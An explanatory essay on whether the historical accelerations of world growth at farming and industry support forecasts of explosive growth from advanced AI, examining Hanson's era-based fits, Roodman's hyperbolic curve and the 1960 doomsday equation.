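# Do past economic transitions support forecasts of the next one under advanced AI?

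## What a forecast from past transitions claims and assumes

World economic growth sped up greatly around the adoption of farming, which began roughly 10,000 years ago, and again around the Industrial Revolution of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Some economists and forecasters infer from these two accelerations that another is likely. They think the probable cause would be advanced AI, meaning machines that can do most of the work people now do. A few also predict how fast the economy would then grow and roughly when the change would come.

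### The record in outline

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known version of the argument and summarised it for general readers in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. By his account, the human population grew from some 10,000 to some 4 million over about two million years of foraging. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 225,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. All three figures are estimates, and the two older ones rest on guesses about population size.

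What doubles every 15 years is gross world product, the total value of the goods and services produced in the world in a year. Nobody can add up that value for the distant past, so economists reconstruct it from population, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. The growth rate is the percentage by which the total rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long it would take to double at that rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the doubling time in years, near enough. Hanson's three eras therefore correspond to growth of about 0.0003%, 0.08% and 4.7% a year, so farming multiplied the rate by about 250 and industry by about 60. (The 15-year figure is on the fast side for this century. On the series that David Roodman (2020) used in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world product took from 2000 to 2019 to double.)

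A growth era, which Hanson calls a growth mode, is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. A regime change is a lasting shift from one pattern of growth or social organisation to another.

### Steady and accelerating growth

Within an era, growth is exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. For example, two economies of size 1 might both start out growing at 2% a year, but one keeps that rate forever while the other's rate rises in proportion to its size.

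| Size | Steady economy: growth rate | Steady economy: year reached | Accelerating economy: growth rate | Accelerating economy: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 35 | 4% | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 69 | 8% | 37.5 |
| 8 | 2% | 104 | 16% | 43.8 |
| 16 | 2% | 139 | 32% | 46.9 |

In the accelerating economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The doubling times (25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on) sum to 50 years, so output reaches infinity in year 50. This is hyperbolic growth, usually written as growth rate = s × y^B, where y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. The equation gives the steady economy when B is 0 and the accelerating one when B is 1. Output becomes infinite by some finite date whenever B is above 0. If B were 0.5, the economy in the table would reach infinite output in year 100.

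Superexponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. An economy that squared its size at fixed intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, would eventually outgrow any exponential but still have a finite size at every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes this class of curves for AI research. It adds that probably nobody in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and that a hyperbolic model can fit well for a while and then stop fitting before the date at which it predicts infinity.

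Both patterns have defenders. Hanson models the whole record as a sequence of exponential eras with jumps between them, while Roodman models it as one accelerating curve on which farming and industry are small fluctuations. Either pattern can lead to what Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls explosive growth. He defines this as growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's pace, which would double the world economy in under three years.

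### Outside views and the choice of comparison

The method behind these forecasts comes from psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. As he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the members guessed they needed about two more years. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished its textbook eight years later.

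The two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the causes at work in the particular case, which here were the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. The expert's recollections gave an outside view, a forecast based on how often or how strongly similar things happened before. The other textbook teams were the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict from. Kahneman attributes the close match to luck. He recommends starting from the outside view and then adjusting it, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

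Hanson applied the method to economic history in *Outside View of Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He complained that almost everyone who wrote about a future AI transition was imagining the details of how it might happen, and he proposed looking at the statistics of earlier transitions instead. Roodman sketches an inside view of the world economy that gives a much less dramatic forecast. On this view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing, output per person in the leading countries has risen at a steady pace for two centuries, and poorer countries will slow down as they catch up.

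The trouble is that any case belongs to many classes at once. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: as Hájek puts it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. In growth forecasting the change can be enormous. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) needed a figure for the effect of AI on growth and took the successive industrial revolutions as its class. On its estimates, the second of these (about 1870 to 1914) multiplied the annual growth rate by 2.24, and the digital revolution after 1970 multiplied it by 2.08. Hanson's class gives multipliers of 60 to 250. Apply a factor of two to an economy that doubles every 15 years and it doubles every seven or eight. Apply Hanson's factors and the doubling time drops to somewhere between three months and three weeks. (His own published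 range is shorter still, a week to a month, probably because his preferred model gives industry an underlying doubling time of about six years.)

The historical record cannot show which reference class is right, because the choice already depends on a judgment about AI. Hanson himself says that most great innovations, including writing and computers, arrived within an era without changing its growth rate. Grouping AI with farming and industry assumes that it will be one of the rare innovations that do.

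### The six steps

Set out in full, the inference from past transitions to the next one needs six things to be true.

1. The early record is good enough to measure growth from. Roodman concedes that certainty about how many people lived, and how well, fades quickly as one goes back. If the figures are too poor, the 250-fold speed-up at farming goes, and with it any pattern across transitions. The acceleration of the last few centuries would remain, as a single case.

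2. The record divides into a few eras by a rule that nobody chose to suit the result. Hanson counts two transitions with some confidence and two more speculatively, reaching back to the growth of animal brains and of the universe. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, fits a different model, to productivity, and gets breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Ben Garfinkel, whose paper is the subject of the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, suspects that if growth was not hyperbolic, each earlier era may have been a hard-to-describe mess under a rough ceiling. Should the divisions turn out to be arbitrary, the number of transitions and the gaps between them mean nothing. A forecast of acceleration could still survive in Roodman's form, as the continuation of one curve.

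3. The transitions are events of one kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who himself expects AI to change the world drastically, attacks this step in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Predicting when a student will finish an assignment from past assignments works, he argues, because there are many cases, each as similar to the next one as they are to each other; it is like drawing balls from one barrel. Brains, foragers, farmers and factories are a handful of very unlike events. If he had to play "reference class tennis" he would pick the origin of life as his comparison, and get a different forecast. Hanson answered in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides this projection, and that what matters is how well grounded each side's abstractions are. If the step fails, farming and industry are two separate stories and the next transition has no class to belong to. Yudkowsky's objection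 does more damage to the numbers than to the bare idea of another acceleration, since even unlike events show that growth rates can change a great deal.

4. Another transition is possible. The reference class contains only transitions that happened, so it cannot show that growth rates have no ceiling. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, makes his forecast conditional on this point and allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits. If it is, the pattern ends with industry.

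5. Advanced AI would cause it. Nothing in a list of dates and doubling times picks out AI, and the case for it is an inside view. Hanson reasons that farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so no advance confined to one of them could lift the whole. Wages, by contrast, take about two-thirds of income directly, and people could build machine workers far faster than they can raise and train human ones. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks an acceleration distinctly possible but expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, to slow it down. If this step fails, growth may still jump one day, but progress in AI will be no guide to when, and AI could spread through the economy with growth hardly changed.

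6. The size and spacing of past transitions carry over to the next. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up, and the amount of growth before it, are fresh draws from the same distributions that produced the earlier ones. Without that assumption one may still expect a jump but can attach no number to it. The spacing is loose even on his own figures. The economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next transition overdue; animal brains doubled 16 times, and that comparison moves the date to about 2075.

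### How much a forecaster can conclude

The most modest conclusion is that a large acceleration should not be dismissed. Davidson calls the attitude behind it the ignorance story: growth has risen greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be strange to rule out another rise. This conclusion holds despite most of the failures above, because it requires only a record good enough to show that growth rates once changed a lot, and no known barrier to their changing again. It does not depend on neat eras, a common kind of event, or AI.

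The claim that an acceleration is probable this century needs either a defensible rate at which such changes arrive or a causal argument about AI strong enough to stand without one. Writers who accept much the same history disagree about how likely an acceleration is, and Hanson's own statements vary. In the May 2000 version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century if the next transition resembled the earlier ones. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests that a new era might appear in that time. Davidson, after adding economic theory and considering a long list of objections, concludes that an acceleration this century is plausible but far from certain.

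The boldest forecasts state a date, a social form or a speed, such as a doubling time of a week to a month. They depend on all six steps, most heavily on the last. Forecasts of dates have a poor history. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Roodman's curve, if extended, reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, but he suggests reading it as directional, meaning that output may yet rise greatly without going infinite. Hanson's forecast of social form, in the Overcoming Bias post, is a political conclusion drawn from four cases, one of which is the appearance of animal brains. He argued that the advantages of going first had shrunk with each transition, and that the next would therefore bring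 only moderate inequality, nothing like a single AI taking over the world.

### The opposite extrapolation

People who reject forecasts from past transitions usually themselves forecast that growth will continue much as it has. Output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years in the frontier economies, which are those with the highest levels of technology and output per person. Davidson calls the projection of that trend to 2100 the standard story. Roodman puts the American average at 1.7% since 1820. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reads Jones's essay as a forecast of slow change, at least for the medium term.

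The forecast of steady 2% growth is also an inference from history. It uses two centuries of data on output per person in the richest countries, whereas Hanson and Roodman use a hundred centuries of data on total output. Total output is the number of people times output per person, and for most of the farming era extra output went into supporting more people. So steady 2% growth in output per person in the richest countries and a world growth rate that has climbed for millennia can both be true. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He would give the steady trend more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and give the accelerating trend more weight as the horizon lengthens. That seems about right. A forecaster in 1700 who expected the slow growth of the past to continue would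 have been wrong within two centuries, though the same forecast would have been right in most earlier centuries.

Even a forecast that a trend will continue "much as it has" depends on which curve is fitted to the past. Fisher and Severini describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises and then levels off, to the spread of the internet and expected use to stabilise at around 72%; in the United States it is now about 92%. The choice of curve also matters for productivity. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare the usual assumption that productivity rises by a constant percentage each year with the alternative that it rises by a constant amount. Something that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. They find strong evidence for constant amounts across countries and periods. If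 they are right, extending the recent past gives a percentage growth rate that slowly declines, and the standard forecast of steady 2% growth assumes that annual gains will keep getting larger.

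## Forecasts from a sequence of exponential eras

Hanson's prediction that the economy could double in weeks comes from a short paper he drafted in 1998 and revised several times in 2000. He fits a few exponential curves to an estimate of world output over two million years and uses the differences between past eras to predict the next one. The curves fit the series well, but the prediction is much less reliable because small choices in the fitting change it enormously.

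### Adding exponentials

Hanson uses 54 estimates of world product. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who converted estimates of past population into estimates of output. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE, which all came from one speculative 1960 source, with two newer estimates. These put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. World product is measured by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

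The growth estimate for the forager era rests on those two figures for nearly its whole length. Growing from 10,000 people to 500,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 220,000 years. Reaching some 4 million around 10,000 BCE takes three more, or one every 250,000 years. The two rates are close, as they would be under steady exponential growth, but the points are so far apart that growth could have varied greatly between them.

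Hanson's simplest model is a sum of exponentials. Suppose one activity starts at 1,000 and doubles every 100 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years. For the first few decades the total grows at almost exactly the slow rate, because the fast activity is too small to matter. The fast activity catches up after about 111 years, and the total's growth rate then approaches the fast rate. In this model, the seeds of farming and industry already existed two million years ago but took a long time to grow large enough to notice.

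Hanson picked the curves that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally in any century. Four exponentials gave an average error of 1.8%, and three gave a visibly worse fit. (The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.)

| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings of output |
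|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 2^7.2, or 150-fold | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 2^8.1, or 270-fold | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 2^3.9, or 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 2^1.9, or 4-fold | more than 6.3 |

Hanson added the animal-brain row for comparison and did not include it in the fit. He based it on fossil evidence about the largest brains, and he grants that brain size is not obviously a kind of economic output.

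Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year era. He thought it appeared only because the extra term smooths the transition from farming to industry, which is too abrupt in a plain sum of exponentials.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

To do without the unnamed era, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another in production. The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

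C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old economy, y is the output of the new one, C is the total, and the power a controls how the two combine. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, the total is the larger of x and y, so the economy switches instantly. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer.

The total grows at a weighted average of the old and new rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new rate. When the power a is large, nearly all the weight shifts to the new rate once y is slightly larger than x, but when a is near zero, the weight stays close to one half even if y is much larger.

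| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings of output | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 2^7.3, or 160-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2^7.9, or 240-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 2^7.2, or 150-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

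The power of 2.4 for farming implies a sharp transition, while the power of 0.094 for industry implies a very gradual one. Hanson interprets the first as substitution, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. He interprets the second as complementarity, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

"Sharp" here is relative to the pace of the new era, so the farming transition was sharper than the industrial one even though it took many more years. The transition is measured here as the time in which the new economy's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90%. For farming, this took about 2,400 years, during which the new economy gained 2.6 doublings on the old one. For industry, it requires 67 doublings at 6.3 years each, or about 430 years, from roughly 1805 to 2235.

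The CES fit puts the world only halfway through the industrial transition in 2020. Its industrial doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. The model puts growth in 2000 at about 5% a year because industry still had less than half the weight. Taken literally, this is odd, because much of today's non-farming economy would have to count as part of the old era, as Hanson concedes.

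In the comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author offers the defence that the Industrial Revolution reached different countries at different times, so a single curve for the whole world has to show it as more gradual than it was in each country. Another commenter answers that a staggered start cannot explain the 12% growth rate, because Britain, where the revolution began, was growing by less than 1% a year at the time. That seems right, since 12% growth spreading outward from Britain should have appeared in Britain's own growth rate.

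Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the new rate before the transition, and proposed science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, "important" discoveries every 20 years and American engineers every 10. He took this as weak support for both fits, arguing that a broad enough measure of scientific activity might double every six years. But none of the three measures he cites grows that fast, and the best documented one, the number of journals, matches the simpler model's doubling time of 15 years.

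### The two-week calculation

To forecast from these tables, Hanson assumes that each transition draws its speed-up at random from one fixed distribution, so past speed-ups are samples of what the next one might be. A doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks. Dividing it by speed-ups of 2^7.2, 2^7.3 and 2^7.9 gives new doubling times of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.4 weeks. Hanson's own figures, from unrounded exponents, are 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

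He also illustrated how such a transition might look if it were as gradual as the industrial one. The same 67 doublings, at 2.3 weeks each, would take about three years. In his illustration, the growth rate in 2041 is 6% above its usual level (for example, 5.3% a year instead of 5%), and an observer the year before would have seen almost no sign of the change. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

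In the four-term fit, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and the four past speed-ups are factors of 2^8.1, 2^7.2, 2^3.9 and 2^1.9. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling every 4 years means growing about 19% a year, which would be extremely fast but below the 30% that Davidson uses to define explosive growth.

Both models use the same data and have eight free parameters each, and their average errors are 1.8% and 1.7%. Their forecasts range from nine days to four years.

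The difference comes from how each model counts the change from farming to industry. The four-term fit splits it into a 15-fold speed-up and a 4-fold speed-up, and smaller speed-ups in the past imply a smaller one next time. Treating the two as a single 57-fold transition would give a next doubling time of about three months. The CES fit also has a single transition but models it as unfinished, with an eventual speed-up of about 150-fold, which gives a next doubling time of two weeks.

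The problem is more general and doesn't depend on curve fitting. Growth sped up about 15,000-fold between the hunting economy and an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years. If that happened in n equal steps, each step multiplied the growth rate by the nth root of 15,000. One more step of the same size gives the following results:

| Steps from hunting to industry | Speed-up per step | Next doubling time |
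|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 124-fold | six weeks |
| 3 | about 25-fold | seven months |
| 6 | about 5-fold | three years |

The more eras a historian identifies in the record, the smaller the predicted next jump in growth rate. With enough eras, the jumps merge into a single accelerating curve. Whether the older data favour steps or a curve is a separate dispute.

Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum has the same ambiguity. It forecasts a doubling time of "a week to a month", which is too short to follow from the 15-year doubling time it starts with. Speed-ups of 60 to 250 times produce roughly that range only if the starting doubling time is about six years, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks.

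The six-year base in the article's range almost certainly comes from an earlier essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. In it, Hanson explains that the economy is still slowly approaching a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years, 150 times faster than farming. With that base, the smallest past speed-up is about 150, so the article should have dropped its multiplier of 60, which was measured from a 15-year doubling time. Used consistently, the six-year base gives a forecast doubling time of one to two weeks, and the 15-year base gives three weeks to three months.

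Hanson also had a causal model of an economy with machine intelligence, which gave slower growth than his historical pattern. A reader commenting on *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes the model's growth rate as 45% a year, with output doubling every 18 months. That doubling time is nearly 40 times longer than the two weeks implied by the historical pattern. A forecaster could therefore accept Hanson's account of why AI would speed up growth and still have no reason to expect growth as fast as the historical pattern implies.

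### Forecasting the date

Hanson estimates the date by applying the same idea to how much the economy grows in each era. The industrial era should last about as many doublings as some earlier era did. He does this once with the four-term fit and twice with the CES fit, and gets ten dates.

| If industry lasts as long as | Four-term fit | CES fit, doublings of world output | CES fit, doublings of the industrial term once it dominates |
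|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed era | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brains | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed before he published them. In the CES fit, the industrial economy had already multiplied output by more than either hunting or farming did, even though the transition to it was not yet complete in the model. Hanson alternatively starts counting doublings only when the industrial term becomes the larger one, in 2020. Then 7.6 doublings at 6.3 years each take 48 years, and the forecast becomes 2067. Redefining what counts as a doubling therefore moves the forecast by 91 years with the same model and data, and nothing in the series favours one definition over the other.

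The 2032 date is near enough to compare with what economists now expect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI but think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They decline to say anything about 2080 or 2100, so their argument doesn't cover most of the dates in the table.

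Hanson tested his method by refitting both models to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The four-term fit predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual factor of 37. The CES fit, which he prefers, predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 rather than 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3). He concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

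The four-term fit's result is impressive, but the industrial acceleration was well under way by 1900. The test shows that an exponential curve fitted to a transition in progress can project the rest of it. That was not in dispute, and it does not show that the method can predict a new era before it starts.

A closer test would put a forecaster in the middle of the farming era with Hanson's method and no later data. Using the CES figures, the forecaster would expect farming to last as many doublings as hunting did, 8.9, and so to end around the year 3200. (The comparison with brains gives about 9700.) The next doubling time would be 909 years divided by 240 or 160, or about four to six years. The predicted speed is quite accurate, particularly if one accepts the underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but the predicted date is more than a thousand years late. This agrees with Hanson's own verdict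 on dates, though it is a single trial.

For the period since Hanson wrote, 2000 to 2019, the CES fit implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold, and the four-term fit implies roughly 2.4-fold. On Roodman's series it doubled. That series differs from Hanson's, so the comparison is loose, but growth has clearly not been climbing towards 12% a year. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* similarly objects that Hanson's particular model leads one to expect continued acceleration, not the slowdown since 1960.

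Hanson has also suggested testing the model against prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model* he argues that growth should have risen smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the full farming rate of 5,000 years ago, much as it rose from 1600 to 1900. He welcomes archaeological finds that stone-tipped spears and village life began earlier than researchers had thought. But he now expects the farming and industrial transitions to be about equally smooth, whereas his fitted powers of 2.4 and 0.094 make the farming transition far sharper. Evidence for a long, slow approach to farming therefore counts against the numbers in the 2000 paper.

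### What two or three draws can establish

Suppose each transition's speed-up is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Then the next speed-up is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With three past speed-ups, the next has a one-in-four chance of being smaller than all of them, a one-in-four chance of being larger than all of them, and a one-in-two chance of falling in between. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore has even odds of containing the next era's doubling time. If the animal-brain era is excluded, only two speed-ups remain and the odds fall to one in three. The ranking also doesn't show how far outside the range the next value might be.

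The closeness of the three exponents (7.2, 7.3 and 7.9) is weak evidence that the distribution is narrow, because two of them depend on questionable choices. The 7.2 relies on a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has observed, and the measured 15 years would make it 5.9. The 7.3 depends on which feature of animals is measured. Hanson combined the mass of the largest animal, which doubled about every 70 million years, with brain size relative to body size, which doubled about every 50 million, to get a doubling time of 34 million years. Body mass alone would have given a speed-up of about 310 and a next doubling time of one week.

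The choice of animal measure has fairly little effect on the forecast speed but a large effect on the date. Counted in doublings of output, the industrial era has already outlasted both hunting and farming, and only the era of animal brain growth, at 16 doublings, lasted longer. With brain growth included, the ranking argument gives roughly even odds that the next transition comes before 2072. Without it, industry has outlasted every era in the sample, so the sample contains no information about when the industrial era might end. The later and more believable dates on this count therefore depend on a single comparison with animal evolution, which Hanson himself calls very speculative.

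Hanson suggests two reasons why transitions might depend on the size of the economy rather than the date. A faster kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or a bigger economy may simply have more chances of stumbling on it. Neither reason explains why successive transitions should be a similar number of doublings apart, or why each new era should be 150 times faster rather than three times. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, is sympathetic to Hanson's conclusion and regards his extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if the eras do follow a regular pattern, but sees no very strong reason to think they do.

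Roodman also points out that if the next era is a draw from the fixed distribution, so is the one after it, and the reasoning leads to a cascade of revolutions ending in a singularity. For example, if each era lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times faster than the last, an era in which the economy doubles every 2.2 weeks ends after 20 weeks. In the next era, the economy doubles every two and a half hours for less than a day, and in the one after that, it doubles every minute. The infinite series of eras ends about a day after the 20 weeks.

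Hanson's model is in effect hyperbolic growth in steps. When the economy grows by a factor of 2^8 or 2^9 between transitions and its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^7 or 2^8 at each one, the growth rate increases as roughly the 0.9 power of the economy's size. Over enough transitions, the model would look much like a smooth curve with a scale exponent of 0.9.

Hanson calls it quite unreasonable to expect infinitely many eras, and thinks it more reasonable to wonder about one more. Even a "slow" next era, with twenty doublings of two years each, would be over in forty years, and he expects the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of that. The fixed distribution would then have to hold for the next transition and fail almost immediately afterward. A forecaster cannot determine from the historical series whether it will fail before or after that transition.

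### How Hanson's forecast has changed

The size and confidence of the forecast have both changed over the years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a June 1998 email to a discussion list, put the next transition about 50 years away and the next doubling time at one month to four years. Hanson's article from the same month on the supply and demand for investment capital put the change roughly a century and a half away, according to the abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. In March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the list that he basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century.

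Between May and December of that year, he made the forecast more tentative but shortened the doubling time. The doubling time is "measured in weeks, not years" in the May abstract and in days in the more cautious December abstract. The concluding sentence changed in the same way. In May, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change, with a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". The later text, which *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, has "could see" and "roughly two weeks or less".

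Hanson's 2008 magazine article is worded more confidently than either. In its opening, he expects a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, where he wrote that the future economy "may follow" a discontinuity "just as dramatic" as those two.

Hanson's later forecasts have slightly slower growth and a later transition. *Testing My Growth Model* predicts a change "within a century or so" that takes under five years and leads to an economy that doubles every month or faster. One reader objected that this was hardly a prediction, since most people who had read it would be dead by 2130. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, the transition comes "sometime in the next few centuries", lasts about a decade, and leads to an economy that doubles every few months or faster.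 The length of the transition follows another pattern, which he had described in *The Growth Groove Game*, that past transitions were shorter than the old era's doubling time and longer than the new era's.

He also seems to have changed how he arrives at the date. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson starts from AI's share of the economy, which he says has long been very low and has risen very slowly. From that he gets a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, with wide uncertainty. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, the AI researcher Ege Erdil still described Hanson as someone who likes to extrapolate the automated share of the economy. Erdil rejected that method, which he said would give a timeline of centuries. In the podcast interview *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, from Info-Tech Research Group, Hanson describes the pattern of past transitions without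 calculating from it. He says that farmers replaced foragers, industrialists replaced farmers, and one should expect something new to replace industry.

Hanson's date for AI already looks much too late. Even Moll and Imas, who argue against fast growth, say that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. Hanson's claim about speed has no date. Once machines with human-level ability are as cheap to rent as human workers, he expects the world to change more in five years than it has in the last three hundred.

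## Forecasts from one continuously accelerating curve

If Hanson's steps were repeated often enough, they would approximate a smooth curve with a scale exponent of about 0.9. Other forecasters, including Roodman, start with a smooth curve and calculate when population or output would become infinite. The most famous date from these forecasts is 13 November 2026.

### Where the infinity comes from

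In the hyperbolic equation, g = s × y^B, a 1% rise in the economy's size y raises the growth rate g by about B%. Therefore, g itself grows at a rate of B × g a year.

It is easier to follow the inverse, 1/g. This is the number of years the economy would need to add its own present size if its yearly gain stayed fixed in absolute terms. At 3% growth, that is 33 years. Under the equation, 1/g falls by exactly B every year:

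d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) × dg/dt = −(1/g²) × B × g² = −B

If the reciprocal of the growth rate starts at 1/g and falls by B each year, it reaches zero after 1/(B × g) years, when the growth rate and output both become infinite.

If an economy is growing at 3% and the exponent B is 1, the model's output becomes infinite in 1/(1 × 0.03) years, or about 33. With B = 0.55, it takes 1/(0.55 × 0.03) years, or about 61. The date depends only on B and the current growth rate, not on the size of the economy, and halving the growth rate doubles the wait.

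Forecasters can use this curve without believing that output will ever become infinite. The doubling time is 0.69/g, so it also falls linearly, by 0.69 × B years every year. With B = 0.55, a doubling time of 20 years should fall to about 16 years after a decade, and forecasters can check that against ordinary statistics.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the idea to population. They pointed out that most animal populations level off as they become crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. But humans can communicate and form what the paper calls coalitions, so a larger population might become better at keeping its members alive. If so, the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

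They gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from the others. The best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The growth rate on this curve is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which makes B almost exactly 1. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which in 2026 was a Friday, though the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

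The fit also looked stable. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, as it had for a hundred generations, so they concluded that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death." They proposed cutting the birth rate by about half.

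It is unclear how seriously they meant this. The historian Alan MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, and that an early draft had humanity "choke" instead. But they fitted the equation to real population estimates, and it predicted population well for a while. The table compares it with the population series in Roodman's paper.

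| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
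| 2019 | 23.2 billion | 7.6 billion | 12.6% | 1.1% |

The curve put the world's population at about 205 billion at the start of 2026. On 13 November 2026, the predicted doomsday, there were about 8.3 billion people, going by the figure in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. The population was growing by roughly 1% a year, about half the peak rate of 2.1%, which *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) dates to 1968. Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where many of them laughed, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

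The population growth rate fell below the curve about two decades before population itself did. The growth rate had been falling since 1968 and was below the curve by about 1974. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) both say that population fell behind around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, says it was still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point. On the series in the table, the lines cross between those two years.

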